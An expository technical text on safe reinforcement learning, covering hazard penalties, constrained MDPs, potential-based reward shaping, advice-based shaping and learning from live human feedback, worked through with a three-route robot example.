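For example, in a short chain, an agent loses 1 for each ordinary step and can either enter the unsafe state at once, ending the episode, or reach the goal in two steps. Task rewards lie between −1 and 0, the diameter is 2 and the controllability is 1, so the formula gives a bound of −2. Calculating the bound directly gives the same result, because the safe path returns −2 and the reward for entering the unsafe state must be lower than that.

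For more complicated maps, the bound can be far higher than necessary. The three-route robot's rewards run from −1 to 9, its longest route takes 9 steps, and the smallest difference in risk between routes is 0.09. With these values, the formula gives a penalty of 1,000, more than twenty times the 44.4 needed for route C. The comparison is only rough, since the theory assumes that unsafe states end the episode. The theory also leaves out policies that never reach an end state, such as staying at the start. A robot that can stay at the start will do so instead of attempting the task at penalties well below 1,000.

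The 2023 version also stated a false converse, that with any milder penalty the optimal policy would be unsafe for every task reward. If the ordinary steps in the chain give zero reward, the safe path returns 0 and a reward of −1 at the unsafe state is enough to deter the agent, although it is milder than −2. If the goal also gives a positive reward, the agent needs no penalty. A penalty milder than the true threshold fails for at least one task reward, but not necessarily for all of them. A 2024 version of *ROSARL* replaces the exact formula with a lower and an upper bound on the Minmax penalty. It also proves that finding the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known method does this efficiently for environments in general.

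The practical algorithm avoids this calculation by tracking the highest and lowest values the agent has estimated for any state and using the gap between them as the penalty. The gap is a proxy for the most return the agent could lose by staying safe. It also adjusts to the scale of the task, so if an operator multiplies all the rewards by ten, the penalty becomes ten times larger.

*ROSARL* tested this on a grid with lava, where the agent sometimes slipped and moved in a random direction. Without slipping, a small penalty was enough. As slips became more common, the agent learned a larger penalty and took a longer path, but it still fell in more often because it started next to the lava. In PointGoal1-Hard, a harder simulated task from Safety Gym, a robot had to reach a goal among hazards, and hitting one ended the episode. Methods that tried to hold the average cost at zero still collided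 often. The learned penalty sharply reduced collisions but also led to a lower task return.

The comparison is informative partly because it set the permitted cost to zero. *ROSARL* points out that earlier work usually permits a large cost, such as 25, so those earlier methods were not designed to reach the lowest possible risk. The learned penalty, by contrast, treats all unsafe states as equally bad, so the robot takes very cautious paths even where an operator would tolerate a small bump.

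In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) still use the value gap as the penalty, but their abstract no longer claims an exact threshold. They present the method as a simple rule that works with any reinforcement learning algorithm and adds no settings to tune. They again report safe policies in complex simulated control tasks.

Working through the rule by hand suggests that the penalty could keep growing. Before any penalty, the three-route robot's state values run from 2, just after it sets out on route C, to 9, one step from the goal. The first penalty is therefore 7, which is enough for route B but not for route C. This penalty lowers the values of risky states, which widens the gap between the highest and lowest values and raises the penalty again. If the current penalty is p, a state from which the agent cannot avoid a hazard that ends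 the episode has a value of −p. If the best state is worth 9, the next penalty is 9 + p, and the one after that is 18 + p. Nothing in the rule stops this growth. An agent that learns to stay away from such states will stop updating their values, which may be why the method works in the experiments.

### What an excessive penalty costs

*Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* (Pham, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018) notes that when a robot must reach a target among obstacles, low collision penalties can make it reckless and high ones can discourage it from exploring. The paper's test task shows how the second problem arises. An agent in a maze gets 10 for reaching the target and loses 10 for falling into a hole or off the edge. At each step, it also loses 0.01 plus 0.01 times its distance from the target, for up to 100 steps.

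An agent that stands still at a distance of 1 loses 2 over the episode. Suppose that, partway through training, it reaches the target in four of every five attempts and falls in the other. Leaving out the small losses per step, it averages about 6, so trying is better than standing still. If the penalty for falling were 100, the same skill would average −12, which is worse than standing still. The agent would then have no incentive to keep trying, though with more practice it might have learned to avoid the holes.

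Large penalties for rare events also make returns noisy, so a learning agent needs many trips to average out the noise. The table gives the estimated number of trips the three-route robot must take on each route it compares before the difference between the best and second-best choices is as large as the typical error in measuring it. Staying at the start always returns 0, so the robot doesn't need to try it.

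| Penalty | Best choice (return) | Second best (return) | Trips needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Route B (4) | Route C (0.9) | about 1 |
| 40 | Route B (1) | Route C (0.6) | about 1,000 |
| 60 | Route C (0.4) | Stay (0) | about 220 |
| 90 | Route C (0.1) | Stay (0) | about 8,000 |

In theory, any penalty between 44.4 and 100 makes the robot choose route C. But with a penalty of 90, route C is better than staying at home by only 0.1 on average, which is hard to detect in training when a rare slip loses 90. One early slip could lead the robot to stay at home. A penalty near 60 is better because it leaves some distance from both thresholds.

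A large penalty can also cause problems when a neural network estimates the values. If the network has to represent values near −1,000 as well as values near 1, an error of 10 is only 1% of the large values, but a similar error on the small ones would be enough to reverse the order of all three routes. Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties can make training numerically unstable when the agent approximates its values. *Safe Value Functions* suggests using the smallest penalty that is large enough, even though a larger one is harmless in its theory.

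### Limiting harm instead of pricing it

An operator may find it easier to say how much harm is acceptable than to choose a penalty for each accident. A constrained MDP records harm as a cost separate from the reward, and the operator sets a limit on the expected cost. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those that stay within the limit.

Suppose the operator allows the robot to enter the hazard on at most 5% of trips. Route B exceeds the limit at 10%, and route C, at 1%, is safer than it has to be. The best policy chooses between them at random, taking route B on 4 trips out of 9 and route C on the other 5. The robot then enters the hazard on exactly 5% of trips and earns about 2.8 on average, compared with 1 for always taking route C.

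The usual way to solve such a problem brings the penalty back, with a weight that the algorithm adjusts. The Lagrangian method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and changes λ according to the harm it observes:

λ ← max(0, λ + β × (observed harm − limit))

λ rises when the agent causes more harm than the limit allows and falls when it causes less. β sets the size of each adjustment.

Let β be 20, start with λ = 0, and suppose the robot fully relearns its best route after each change in λ. It begins with route A and enters the hazard every time, so λ rises to 20 × 0.95 = 19. The robot switches to route B, where its harm of 0.1 exceeds the limit by 0.05, so λ rises by 1 at each update. After 26 more updates, λ is 45 and the robot switches to route C. Its harm is now below the limit, so λ falls by 0.8 to 44.2, and the robot returns to route B. From then on, λ moves up and down around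 44.4, and the robot uses route B in 4 of every 9 rounds.

The method has found the right penalty and, over many rounds, the right mixture of routes, but the robot never has a single policy that meets the limit and earns 2.8. If training stops while it is on route B, the robot will enter the hazard twice as often as allowed. *Safe Value Functions* explains why a fixed penalty can't solve this. At exactly 44.4, routes B and C have the same return, so every mixture of them is optimal, including always taking route B. Any higher penalty makes the robot more cautious than the limit requires, and any lower one makes it exceed the limit. This problem doesn't arise in deterministic tasks with a limit of zero, where a large enough penalty leaves only safe policies optimal.

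In practice the robot doesn't relearn fully between updates, and it must estimate its harm from a limited number of trips. The weight can then rise long after the policy has become safe, or fall too far before the next accident. Early training is especially difficult because the policy hasn't yet learned where the limits are. *SafeMPO* (Mattick, 2026) addresses this by first computing an improved set of action choices that is guaranteed to move towards the permitted region, then training a neural network to copy them. The method was more stable early in training, and even its simplest version matched or beat carefully tuned alternatives.

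Meeting a limit on average harm doesn't rule out a disaster. Suppose the limit is an average of 25 units of damage per trip. One robot scrapes a wall on every trip, doing 24 units of damage each time. Another does no damage on 99 trips and 2,400 units on the hundredth. Both average 24, so both satisfy the limit. An ordinary penalty has the same weakness, because expected return is also an average. A catastrophe with a penalty of 1,000 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening lowers the expected return by 0.1, so the three-route robot would accept that risk to save a single step.

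Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) therefore ask for constraints that hold with probability one, and give landing an aircraft as an example of a task that needs them. They add the safety constraint to the agent's state and reshape its objective to match. In a version for accumulated damage, the state records how much of the damage allowance remains, and the agent receives a large penalty once the allowance is used up. The agent can then drive normally while it has plenty left and slow down when it has little, which a fixed penalty per scrape gives it no reason to do. The second robot's hundredth trip would break such a limit, whatever happened on the other 99. If the allowance is zero entries into the hazard, the three-route robot can be certain of respecting it only by staying at the start.

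## Additions that leave the best behaviour unchanged

The penalties so far were meant to change which route is best. Additions meant only to speed up learning should leave the best policy unchanged, but badly designed ones can change it. For example, an agent that earns a bonus for every step towards its goal may learn to go round in circles collecting the bonus. The form of addition that Ng and colleagues identified avoids this problem.

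The operator first gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually higher for more promising states. The shaping term for moving from s to s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. Potential works much like height on a hill. A walker who circles back to the starting point has climbed as far as they have descended, so they gain no height.

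### Why the additions cancel

Take an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N. The shaping terms, discounted like any other reward, add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third takes that away. Only the potentials of the first and last states survive this telescoping sum:

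shaped return = task return + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The term −Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy, because the agent's choices don't affect where it starts. The term γ^N Φ(s_N) disappears if the last state has a potential of zero. It also disappears in a task that never ends, as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, because γ^N shrinks towards zero. Every policy's shaped return is then its task return minus the same constant, so shaping doesn't change how policies rank.

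The argument also works from any later state. An action worth Q(s, a) under the task reward is worth Q(s, a) − Φ(s) under the shaped reward. This subtracts the same amount from every action in s, so the best action is still the best. Φ(s) is also the same for every policy, so a policy within 1 unit of the best shaped return is also within 1 unit of the best task return.

### What "necessary" means

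Ng and colleagues also prove that this form is necessary, in the sense that for any other addition, there are some transition probabilities and some task reward for which the best policy changes. Other additions may still leave the best policy unchanged in a particular task.

A small plain penalty can leave the best route unchanged on one map but change it on another, so an operator who had seen only the first map would think it harmless. If the three-route robot loses 1.5 for entering the hazard, route A returns 5.5 and route B returns 4.85, so route A is still best. Now suppose route B takes four steps instead of five, with the same chance of slipping. Under the task reward alone, route A is still better, returning 7 to route B's 6. With the penalty, route B is better, returning 5.85 to route A's 5.5.

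Such cases are simple to build when γ is 1. If F is not a difference of potentials, it must add up to different totals along two paths between the same two states. If the total is 3 higher along the first path, someone can design a task in which the agent must choose between the two paths and the task reward favours the second by 1. The shaped reward then favours the first by 2.

Grześ (2017) notes in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that the proofs of necessity rely on hand-built examples like this. If the operator knows the transition probabilities, other additions can be safe too. For example, a bonus with the same expected value for every state and action leaves the best behaviour unchanged in a task that never ends. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by characterizing all the reward changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies.

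Bahrpeyma describes several other methods that preserve the best policy under extra assumptions. Researchers developed them mostly for curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states and don't naturally take the potential form. One, ADOPS, uses the agent's own value estimates to correct the bonus during training, so that actions worse under the task reward stay worse when the bonus is added. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, ADOPS kept the benefit of the bonus, while earlier corrections closer to the potential form did no better than exploring without a bonus.

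### Charging for danger and refunding the charge

Suppose the operator gives the hazard a potential of −50 and every other state a potential of 0. With γ at 1, the robot loses 50 when it enters the hazard and gets 50 back when it leaves.

| Choice | Task return | With a plain penalty of 50 | With a potential of −50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Route A, across | 7 | −43 | 7 |
| Route B, beside | 5 | 0 | 5 |
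| Route C, around | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Stay at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The plain penalty makes route C the best choice. The potential leaves route A the best, and a potential of −5,000 would do the same.

The penalty still cancels out with discounting. With γ at 0.9, the robot loses 45 on entering the hazard and gains 50 on leaving one step later, which is worth 45 at the moment of entry. If it stays in the hazard, it receives 0.9 × (−50) + 50 = 5 at every step. In a log of rewards, this would look like a reward for being in danger, but it only makes up for the delay in receiving the 50.

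So a potential can't correct a task reward that favours danger, but the same cancellation protects a sound task reward from bad advice. Suppose the operator has added a plain penalty of 60 for the hazard, so that route C is best with a return of 0.4. A colleague then mistakenly marks a harmless cell on route C as dangerous. If the mark is a plain penalty of 5, route C returns −4.6 and the robot stays at the start. If it is a potential of −5, route C still returns 0.4.

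An operator can combine plain penalties with potentials, because the theorem holds for any task reward, including one that already contains a safety penalty. The operator first adds plain penalties for dangers that the task reward gets wrong and treats the sum as the new task reward, then uses potentials to give hints about how to reach the goal.

### The end of the episode

The leftover term γ^N Φ(s_N) matters when episodes end. Grześ gives an example with two final states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives 100 and has a potential of 10. From a state with a potential of 0 that is one step away from both, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ. The agent prefers the first state whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, even though the second gives more reward.

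Setting the potential of every final state to zero solves the problem, because the last shaping reward then cancels whatever potential the agent has built up. Grześ had earlier suggested setting the last shaping reward to zero instead. This only moves the problem back a step, since the states just before the two endings can have different potentials and the agent would keep the difference.

Many training programs also stop an episode after a fixed number of steps. The state the agent is in at that moment is the episode's final state, so its potential must be zero at that point, although the same state can keep its usual potential in other episodes. Programmers can easily miss this because they normally write the potential as a function of the state alone.

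If the episode ends at the hazard, the hazard is a final state, so the condition requires its potential to be zero and the mark has no effect. Route A then returns −2 with or without the mark. If the operator leaves the potential at −50, the robot never regains the 50 it lost on entering the hazard, and route A returns −52. The potential then acts as an ordinary penalty of 50, which may be what the operator wants, but it no longer preserves the best policy under the task reward.

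### Potentials that change during training

An operator may want to revise the hints while the agent is learning. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved in 2012 that this is safe if each potential comes from the right moment:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time the agent reached s, and t′ is the time it reaches s′. Suppose the operator changes the hazard's potential from −50 to −80 while the robot is inside. The robot lost 50 on entering, so it must gain 50 on leaving. If the program used the new potential to calculate the reward for leaving, the robot would gain 80, for a net gain of 30 from crossing the hazard.

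The terms again cancel in pairs, whatever the reason for the change. Final states still need a potential of zero, and in a task that never ends the potentials must stay within fixed bounds.

### Shaping as a first guess

In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) showed that, for a Q-learner with a table, potential-based shaping is the same as starting from different estimates. A learner that starts with estimates Q₀(s, a) and receives the shaping term is equivalent to one that starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only the task reward, if both have the same experiences.

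Each update depends on the gap between a new estimate and the old one. The shaping term adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to that gap for the first learner, and the starting estimates for s′ and s add the same amount for the second. Both tables therefore change by the same amount at every update, and they always differ by Φ(s). Since this difference is the same for every action in a state, the two learners behave identically if they choose by comparing the values of actions within a state. Most learners choose this way, including those that sometimes pick an action at random.

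After the three-route robot has learned without a penalty, its estimates are 7 for choosing route A, 8 for the step into the hazard and 9 for the step out. The operator then gives the hazard a potential of −50 and keeps the learning rate at 0.5. On the first run, the estimate for the step into the hazard drops from 8 to −17. On the second, the estimate for route A drops from 7 to −5.5. On the third, the robot takes route B, just as it did after the plain penalty of 20.

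This time the change doesn't last, because the step out of the hazard now includes the refund, so the estimate for that step rises towards 59. If the robot keeps trying route A occasionally, its estimate for the route is back above 5 after nine more crossings, and the robot returns to that route. An operator could have produced exactly the same runs without adding any reward, by lowering the estimate for the step out of the hazard from 9 to −41.

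A negative potential on a hazard is a pessimistic first guess at its value, and the robot corrects it by crossing the hazard. A robot that stops exploring early might stay on route B, but only because it hasn't finished learning.

The equivalence also suggests using the true value of each state as the potential, since that is the best first guess. Ng and colleagues approximated this value for a grid in which each step gives a reward of −1 and an attempted move succeeds 80% of the time, with a random move otherwise. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8.

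Wiewiora cites earlier results on tasks where the agent has to find a goal. If the agent's starting estimates are below the true values, the time it needs to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If the estimates are above the true values and actions have no random effects, that time grows only polynomially. An operator who covers a map with strongly negative potentials may therefore make learning much slower.

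The effect of a potential also depends on the learning algorithm. R-max builds a model of the environment and treats any action it hasn't tried often enough as leading to a state of the highest possible value. Grześ shows that potentials on unknown states affect R-max's exploration, while those on known states don't. He proves that the algorithm's value estimates stay optimistic if the potentials on unknown states are zero or positive. The proof doesn't cover a negative potential on an unexplored hazard, which is probably the most natural warning to give.

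### Advice that doesn't come as a potential

People often give advice about actions, such as "brake here", which can be hard to turn into potentials. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an expert who wants to encourage the same action in two states, so she gives it a potential of 1 in each. If the action leads from the first state to the second and the agent then repeats it, the shaping term for the first action with γ = 1 is 1 − 1 = 0, so the agent gets no encouragement for that action.

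Their method, dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA), lets the expert write the advice as an ordinary reward, R†, and works out the potentials automatically. While the agent learns its Q-values, it also learns a second table, Φ(s, a), using −R† as the reward. Once this table has settled, its entries satisfy, on average,

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

which rearranges to

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a)

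The left side has the form of potential-based shaping, and the right side is the expert's advice. The agent would seem to get the advice exactly as the expert wrote it, along with the guarantee that the best behaviour stays the same.

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested DPBA on a 20 × 20 grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. The advice gave a reward of 1 for every move right or down. When they added this advice directly to the reward, the agent found a loop that let it keep collecting the extra reward, and it got worse at reaching the goal as training went on. With DPBA, it learned much faster than an agent without advice. They also tested DPBA on cart-pole, a standard test in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The advice rewarded pushing in the direction the pole was leaning. The DPBA agent learned to balance the pole sooner than agents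 using any of the alternatives, and balanced it reliably after about 30 episodes.

But an agent that receives R† on average is learning from R + R†, and nothing in the theorem ensures that an arbitrary R† leaves the best policy unchanged. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found the error in the proof.

Potentials in DPBA depend on the action as well as the state, so shaping lowers the value of each action by a different amount, and the agent has to add that amount back before comparing actions. The amount is the current potential, Φ_t(s, a). Harutyunyan and colleagues had concluded that it was the initial potential, Φ₀(s, a), so they could avoid any correction by starting the potentials at zero. But the initial potential is the right amount only for the first state and action the agent visits.

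The 2015 experiments had used only helpful advice. Behboudian and colleagues built a 2 × 2 grid in which an "expert" gave a reward of 1 for every move away from the goal. The DPBA agent never settled on the best policy, even when it explored more. Adding back the current potential fixed this, but the agent then learned more slowly with helpful advice than with none. Helpful advice pushes the potentials further below zero as the agent learns them. The correction uses the latest potentials, which are lower than the ones in the rewards the agent has already learned from, so it takes away more than the advice had added and discourages the advised actions.

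### Fading the advice out

Behboudian and colleagues propose a simpler method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which doesn't change the reward. The agent learns Q from the task reward alone and learns a separate table of advice values, A(s, a), from R†. It then chooses the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + ξA(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. From then on, the agent acts on the task reward alone.

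On the 2 × 2 grid, PIES found the best policy despite the bad advice. Good advice sped up learning only a little, since an agent without advice needs very few episodes there. The benefit was clearer on the 20 × 20 grid and cart-pole, where PIES with good advice learned faster than both the corrected DPBA and an agent without advice. Behboudian and colleagues tried bad advice only on the small grid. They also picked the best C for each case, which on that grid was 5 for the bad advice and 50 for the good advice. An operator who doesn't know how good the advice is can't choose C this way.

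PIES doesn't solve the problem of a task reward that favours danger either. Suppose the advice is a penalty of 20 for the hazard, C is 50, and the robot has learned both tables. Route A scores 7 − 20ξ and route B scores 5 − 2ξ, so the robot takes route B until ξ falls below about 0.11 in the 46th episode, and it crosses the hazard from then on.

### Potentials from a vision-language model

Writing good potentials usually takes expert work. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, get them from a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. Their program gives the model two camera images from training and a short description of the goal, and asks which image is closer to the goal. A second network learns from these answers to score images, and the program converts each score into a potential between 0 and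 0.9.

Final states again get a potential of zero, so the agent can lose as much as 0.9 on the step into a final goal state. The potentials are kept below 1 so that the agent, which gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, still receives a positive total reward for that step.

They tested the method on seven simulated robot-arm tasks, using vision-language models small enough to run on one graphics processor. The models often chose the wrong image. Always picking the first image would have been right 49.5% of the time. The table compares using the learned score as a potential with adding it directly to the task reward. The baseline for both is an agent that receives only the task reward, which is 1 for each step at the goal and 0 otherwise.

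| Task | Correct answers | Score used as a potential | Score added directly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open a microwave | 75% | faster | about as good as the potential |
| Turn on a burner | 70% | faster | interfered with learning |
| Flip a light switch | 60% | faster | interfered with learning |
| Press a button | 59% | faster | interfered with learning |
| Open a window | 55% | faster | about as good as the potential |
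| Open a door | 49% | slightly better | worse than the baseline |
| Open a drawer | 48% | slightly better | worse than the baseline |

On the button task, the agent trained with potentials learned faster than one trained with a detailed reward written by people. These comparisons use only five training runs per method, so the small differences could be noise.

Müller and Kudenko also replaced the vision-language model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate, and tested each rate in 20 runs of the door task. When every answer was wrong, the potentials steered the arm away from the goal. The agents started more slowly than the baseline but still learned the task and eventually did better than the baseline. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even misleading potentials may have made the agents explore more efficiently.

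These errors leave the best policy unchanged only because the added rewards cancel out. If a vision-language model correctly gave a hazard a low score, the robot would lose reward on entering and regain it on leaving, as with the potential of −50. To keep the robot out, the operator would have to turn the score into a plain penalty, and the model's mistakes could then change the best policy.

### What carries over to neural networks

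The theorem is about which policies are optimal for a task, and it holds whether the agent uses a table or a neural network. But it doesn't guarantee that a network will find one of those policies. Bahrpeyma examines where the practice of deep learning differs from the theory.

Many deep learning agents store past steps and learn from them repeatedly, which causes problems if the potentials have changed since. Suppose the hazard's potential was −50 when the robot crossed it and is now −80. If the program updates only the potential of the state the robot enters in each stored step, the robot loses 80 on entering the hazard but regains only 50 on leaving it, an accidental penalty of 30 that is enough to make it prefer route B. Müller and Kudenko's program restores the cancellation by recomputing both potentials with the current values. Each change to the potentials still gives the network new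 rewards to fit, and Bahrpeyma regards the effect on learning as an open question.

The equivalence between shaping and setting initial estimates is also less certain for neural networks. Wiewiora proved it for tables, where an update changes only one entry. An update to a neural network usually changes its estimates for many states at once, so shaping its rewards may not have the same effect as giving it better initial estimates.

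Bahrpeyma, Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that adding a constant to every non-final potential measurably affects how well shaping works in deep reinforcement learning, even though it can't change the best policy. With γ at 0.99, for example, adding 10 lowers the reward by 0.1 on each ordinary step and by 10 on the final step. After discounting, these reductions add up to the same total for every policy.

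There are only partial results on how much a hint speeds up learning. One line of work links learning time to the number of decisions between an action and the next informative reward, and a good potential can reduce that number. Another proves that particular shaping terms reduce the experience an agent needs, but only for one specific exploration method. For most tasks, the operator still has to train the agent with and without the hint and compare the results.

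## How live human feedback becomes reward

In the examples so far, the operator chose the shaping term before training and attached it to a state, an action or a transition. Many people would find it easier to watch the agent and react when it does something good or bad. A program then has to turn those reactions into a signal the agent can learn from.

The program could treat each reaction as the shaping term. If the operator presses a "bad" key while the robot is heading for the hazard, the program subtracts 1 from the reward for the current step. Thomaz and Breazeal built a learner like this for a virtual kitchen, where the agent learned from the sum of the human's reward and the environment's. But people react late, so the penalty may fall on the wrong step. A key press also gives the agent no information about similar situations, and the feedback stops when the operator leaves.

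### Predicting the operator's feedback

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, address these problems with TAMER, a framework in which the agent learns to predict the feedback. The operator watches the agent on a screen and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent keeps a model, Ĥ(s, a), of the feedback the operator would give for action a in state s. If the model is a table, each press h changes one entry:

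Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α [ h − Ĥ(s, a) ]

The agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback, and it can go on doing so after the operator has left.

A table can't extend the feedback to new states, so Knox and Stone used a weighted sum of features of the state and action to predict it. Each press adjusts the weights, which also changes the predictions for similar states. In their driving task, criticising an action at one position and speed also lowers its predicted feedback at nearby positions and speeds.

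Unlike the Q-learning update, this one has no term for the value of the next state. TAMER leaves it out because a person who sees the robot turn towards the hazard already knows where the turn leads, so the judgement takes the consequences into account. (COACH, a later method, instead reads feedback as a comparison with the agent's current behaviour.)

This can make learning very fast. Suppose all predictions start at 0, α is 0.5, and the operator presses "bad" (−1) as the three-route robot sets off on route A. The prediction for that choice falls to −0.5, and on the next run the robot chooses another route. With a plain penalty of 20 in the hazard, it crossed the hazard twice more before switching routes.

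If the operator instead waits until the robot drives into the hazard, the model learns that the step into the hazard is bad, but by then the robot can't turn back. TAMER doesn't apply the criticism to the earlier choice of route, so the robot sets off on route A every time. The operator therefore has to criticise the robot when it chooses route A.

The model doesn't change when the operator presses nothing, because silence may mean the operator has looked away or is satisfied. The agent doesn't need to try actions at random, as long as the operator criticises every unwanted action until another one looks better. This fails when the operator doesn't know about a good action. If the operator approves of route B and has never thought of route C, the agent will never try route C.

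TAMER ignores the task reward altogether, and Bahrpeyma accordingly classes it as replacing the reward, not adding to it.

### Which steps a key press refers to

Knox and Stone used two games, Tetris and Mountain Car. In Tetris, the agent places less than one piece per second, so a key press clearly refers to the latest piece. In Mountain Car, a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb one of them. It acts about every 0.15 seconds, so by the time a person has reacted, the car has already taken another action.

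Knox and Stone therefore divide each press among the recent steps. They choose a probability distribution for the operator's delay, and each step's share, called its credit, is the probability that the press refers to it. For Mountain Car they assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If a press comes just as a step ends, the credits are:

| Step | Time inside the 0.2–0.6 s window | Credit |
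| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.15 s ago | none | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 s ago | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 s ago | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 s ago | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

The latest step gets no credit because people can't respond in under 0.2 seconds. The program compares the value of the press with the credit-weighted average of the predictions for the steps, then divides the correction among the steps in proportion to their credit. If every prediction in the table starts at 0, α is 0.5 and the press is −1, the predictions for the three earlier steps fall by 0.125, 0.1875 and 0.1875.

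At least some of that blame is probably undeserved. Knox and Stone accept that their assumption of a single target will sometimes be wrong, but they expect the effect to be small because credit is spread across several actions. An action that often occurs just before criticism will receive more blame than one that occurred near it only once.

### How well people trained the agents

Nine people trained Tetris agents and nineteen trained Mountain Car agents, and at least a quarter of each group couldn't program. The instructions on Knox and Stone's *Supplemental site for Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* allow Tetris trainers about ten minutes of practice and fifteen for the real experiment.

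After two practice runs, the operators trained new Tetris agents that cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. A learner that used only the game's reward cleared 5 lines at that stage and peaked at 50 after about 120 games. But the best automatic methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game after thousands of games. Most of the operators had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

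Knox and Stone compared TAMER, which learns from human feedback, with SARSA(λ), a relative of Q-learning that learns from the task reward, in Mountain Car. TAMER did better for the first five episodes, but a SARSA(λ) agent tuned for longer training then caught up and reached a higher final score.

### Eight ways to combine feedback with the task reward

In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) tried to get both advantages. They took finished feedback models from two of the Mountain Car operators, one whose agent had performed about average and one whose agent had performed best. They used each model in eight ways to help a SARSA(λ) agent over 500 episodes. In the table, w is a weight that shrinks by 2% after each episode, and c is a fixed weight.

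| Use of the feedback model | Result compared with SARSA(λ) alone |
| --- | --- |
| Add wĤ(s, a) to the reward | better |
| Give the agent Ĥ(s, a) as an extra input for estimating Q | worse |
| Start the Q-values at a multiple of Ĥ | small, inconsistent gain |
| Add cĤ(s, a) to Q, both when choosing and when learning | better |
| Offer the model's preferred action as an extra option | better with one model, much worse with the other |
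| Add wĤ(s, a) to Q only when choosing an action | best |
| Take the model's preferred action with a probability that shrinks over time | second best |
| Use the highest Ĥ in each state as its potential | little effect |

These results are for agents that started with low Q-values. Most of the methods did worse when the Q-values started too high, because a high estimate can only fall as the agent gains experience. An agent that keeps trying the recommended actions lowers their values first, and the actions it hasn't tried begin to look better.

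The potential-based version keeps the optimal policy but helped little. A potential needs information about which states are better. Knox and Stone suggest that people's feedback contains little of this information and mostly concerns which action is better in a given state.

Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, retested four of the successful methods on Mountain Car and on the pole-balancing task cart-pole. The best two on both tasks were "action biasing", which adds the predicted feedback to Q only when the agent chooses an action, and "control sharing", which sometimes lets the feedback model choose the action. Adding the feedback to the reward did worst, and on cart-pole it made no significant difference even at the best weight they tried. They conclude that feedback helps more when it directly affects the choice of action than when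 it changes what the agent learns from each step.

The three-route robot example shows why adding the feedback to the reward can go wrong. Suppose there is no hazard penalty, the weight is 2, and the feedback model predicts −1 for every step on route A, 1 on route B and 0.8 on route C.

| Route | Task return | Steps | Return with feedback added to reward | Score with feedback added to the choice |
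| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, across | 7 | 3 | 7 − 6 = 1 | 7 − 2 = 5 |
| B, beside | 5 | 5 | 5 + 10 = 15 | 5 + 2 = 7 |
| C, around | 1 | 9 | 1 + 14.4 = 15.4 | 1 + 1.6 = 2.6 |

The operator prefers route B to route C, and route B also earns more task reward. But when the program adds the feedback to the reward, the robot takes route C because that route has more steps on which to collect approval. The operator already considers the rest of the route in each judgement, so adding up the judgements counts the same consequences several times. Action biasing uses only the operator's judgement of the choice at the start, so the robot takes route B.

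Knox and Stone treat the feedback only as guidance, so its weight shrinks during training, as the weight on advice does in PIES. If the weight falls by 2% per episode, the robot with action biasing starts crossing the hazard again after 35 episodes. An operator who wants to overrule the task reward has to keep the weight high or add a lasting penalty.

### Stepping in during training

A weight that shrinks on a schedule doesn't suit an operator who steps in halfway through training, because by then it may be close to zero. In the second half of the 2012 paper, Knox and Stone make the weight depend on where and when the operator last gave feedback. The program keeps a number between 0 and 1, called a trace, for each region of the state space. During training, the trace for the agent's current region rises by up to 0.2 per step. At every step without training, all the traces shrink by a constant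 factor. The weight on the feedback model is then

β = c × (average trace, weighted by how close the current state is to each region)

The agent therefore follows the feedback model where the operator has recently been active and its own Q-values elsewhere. Once the operator stops giving feedback, the model's influence fades and the agent goes back to learning from the task reward.

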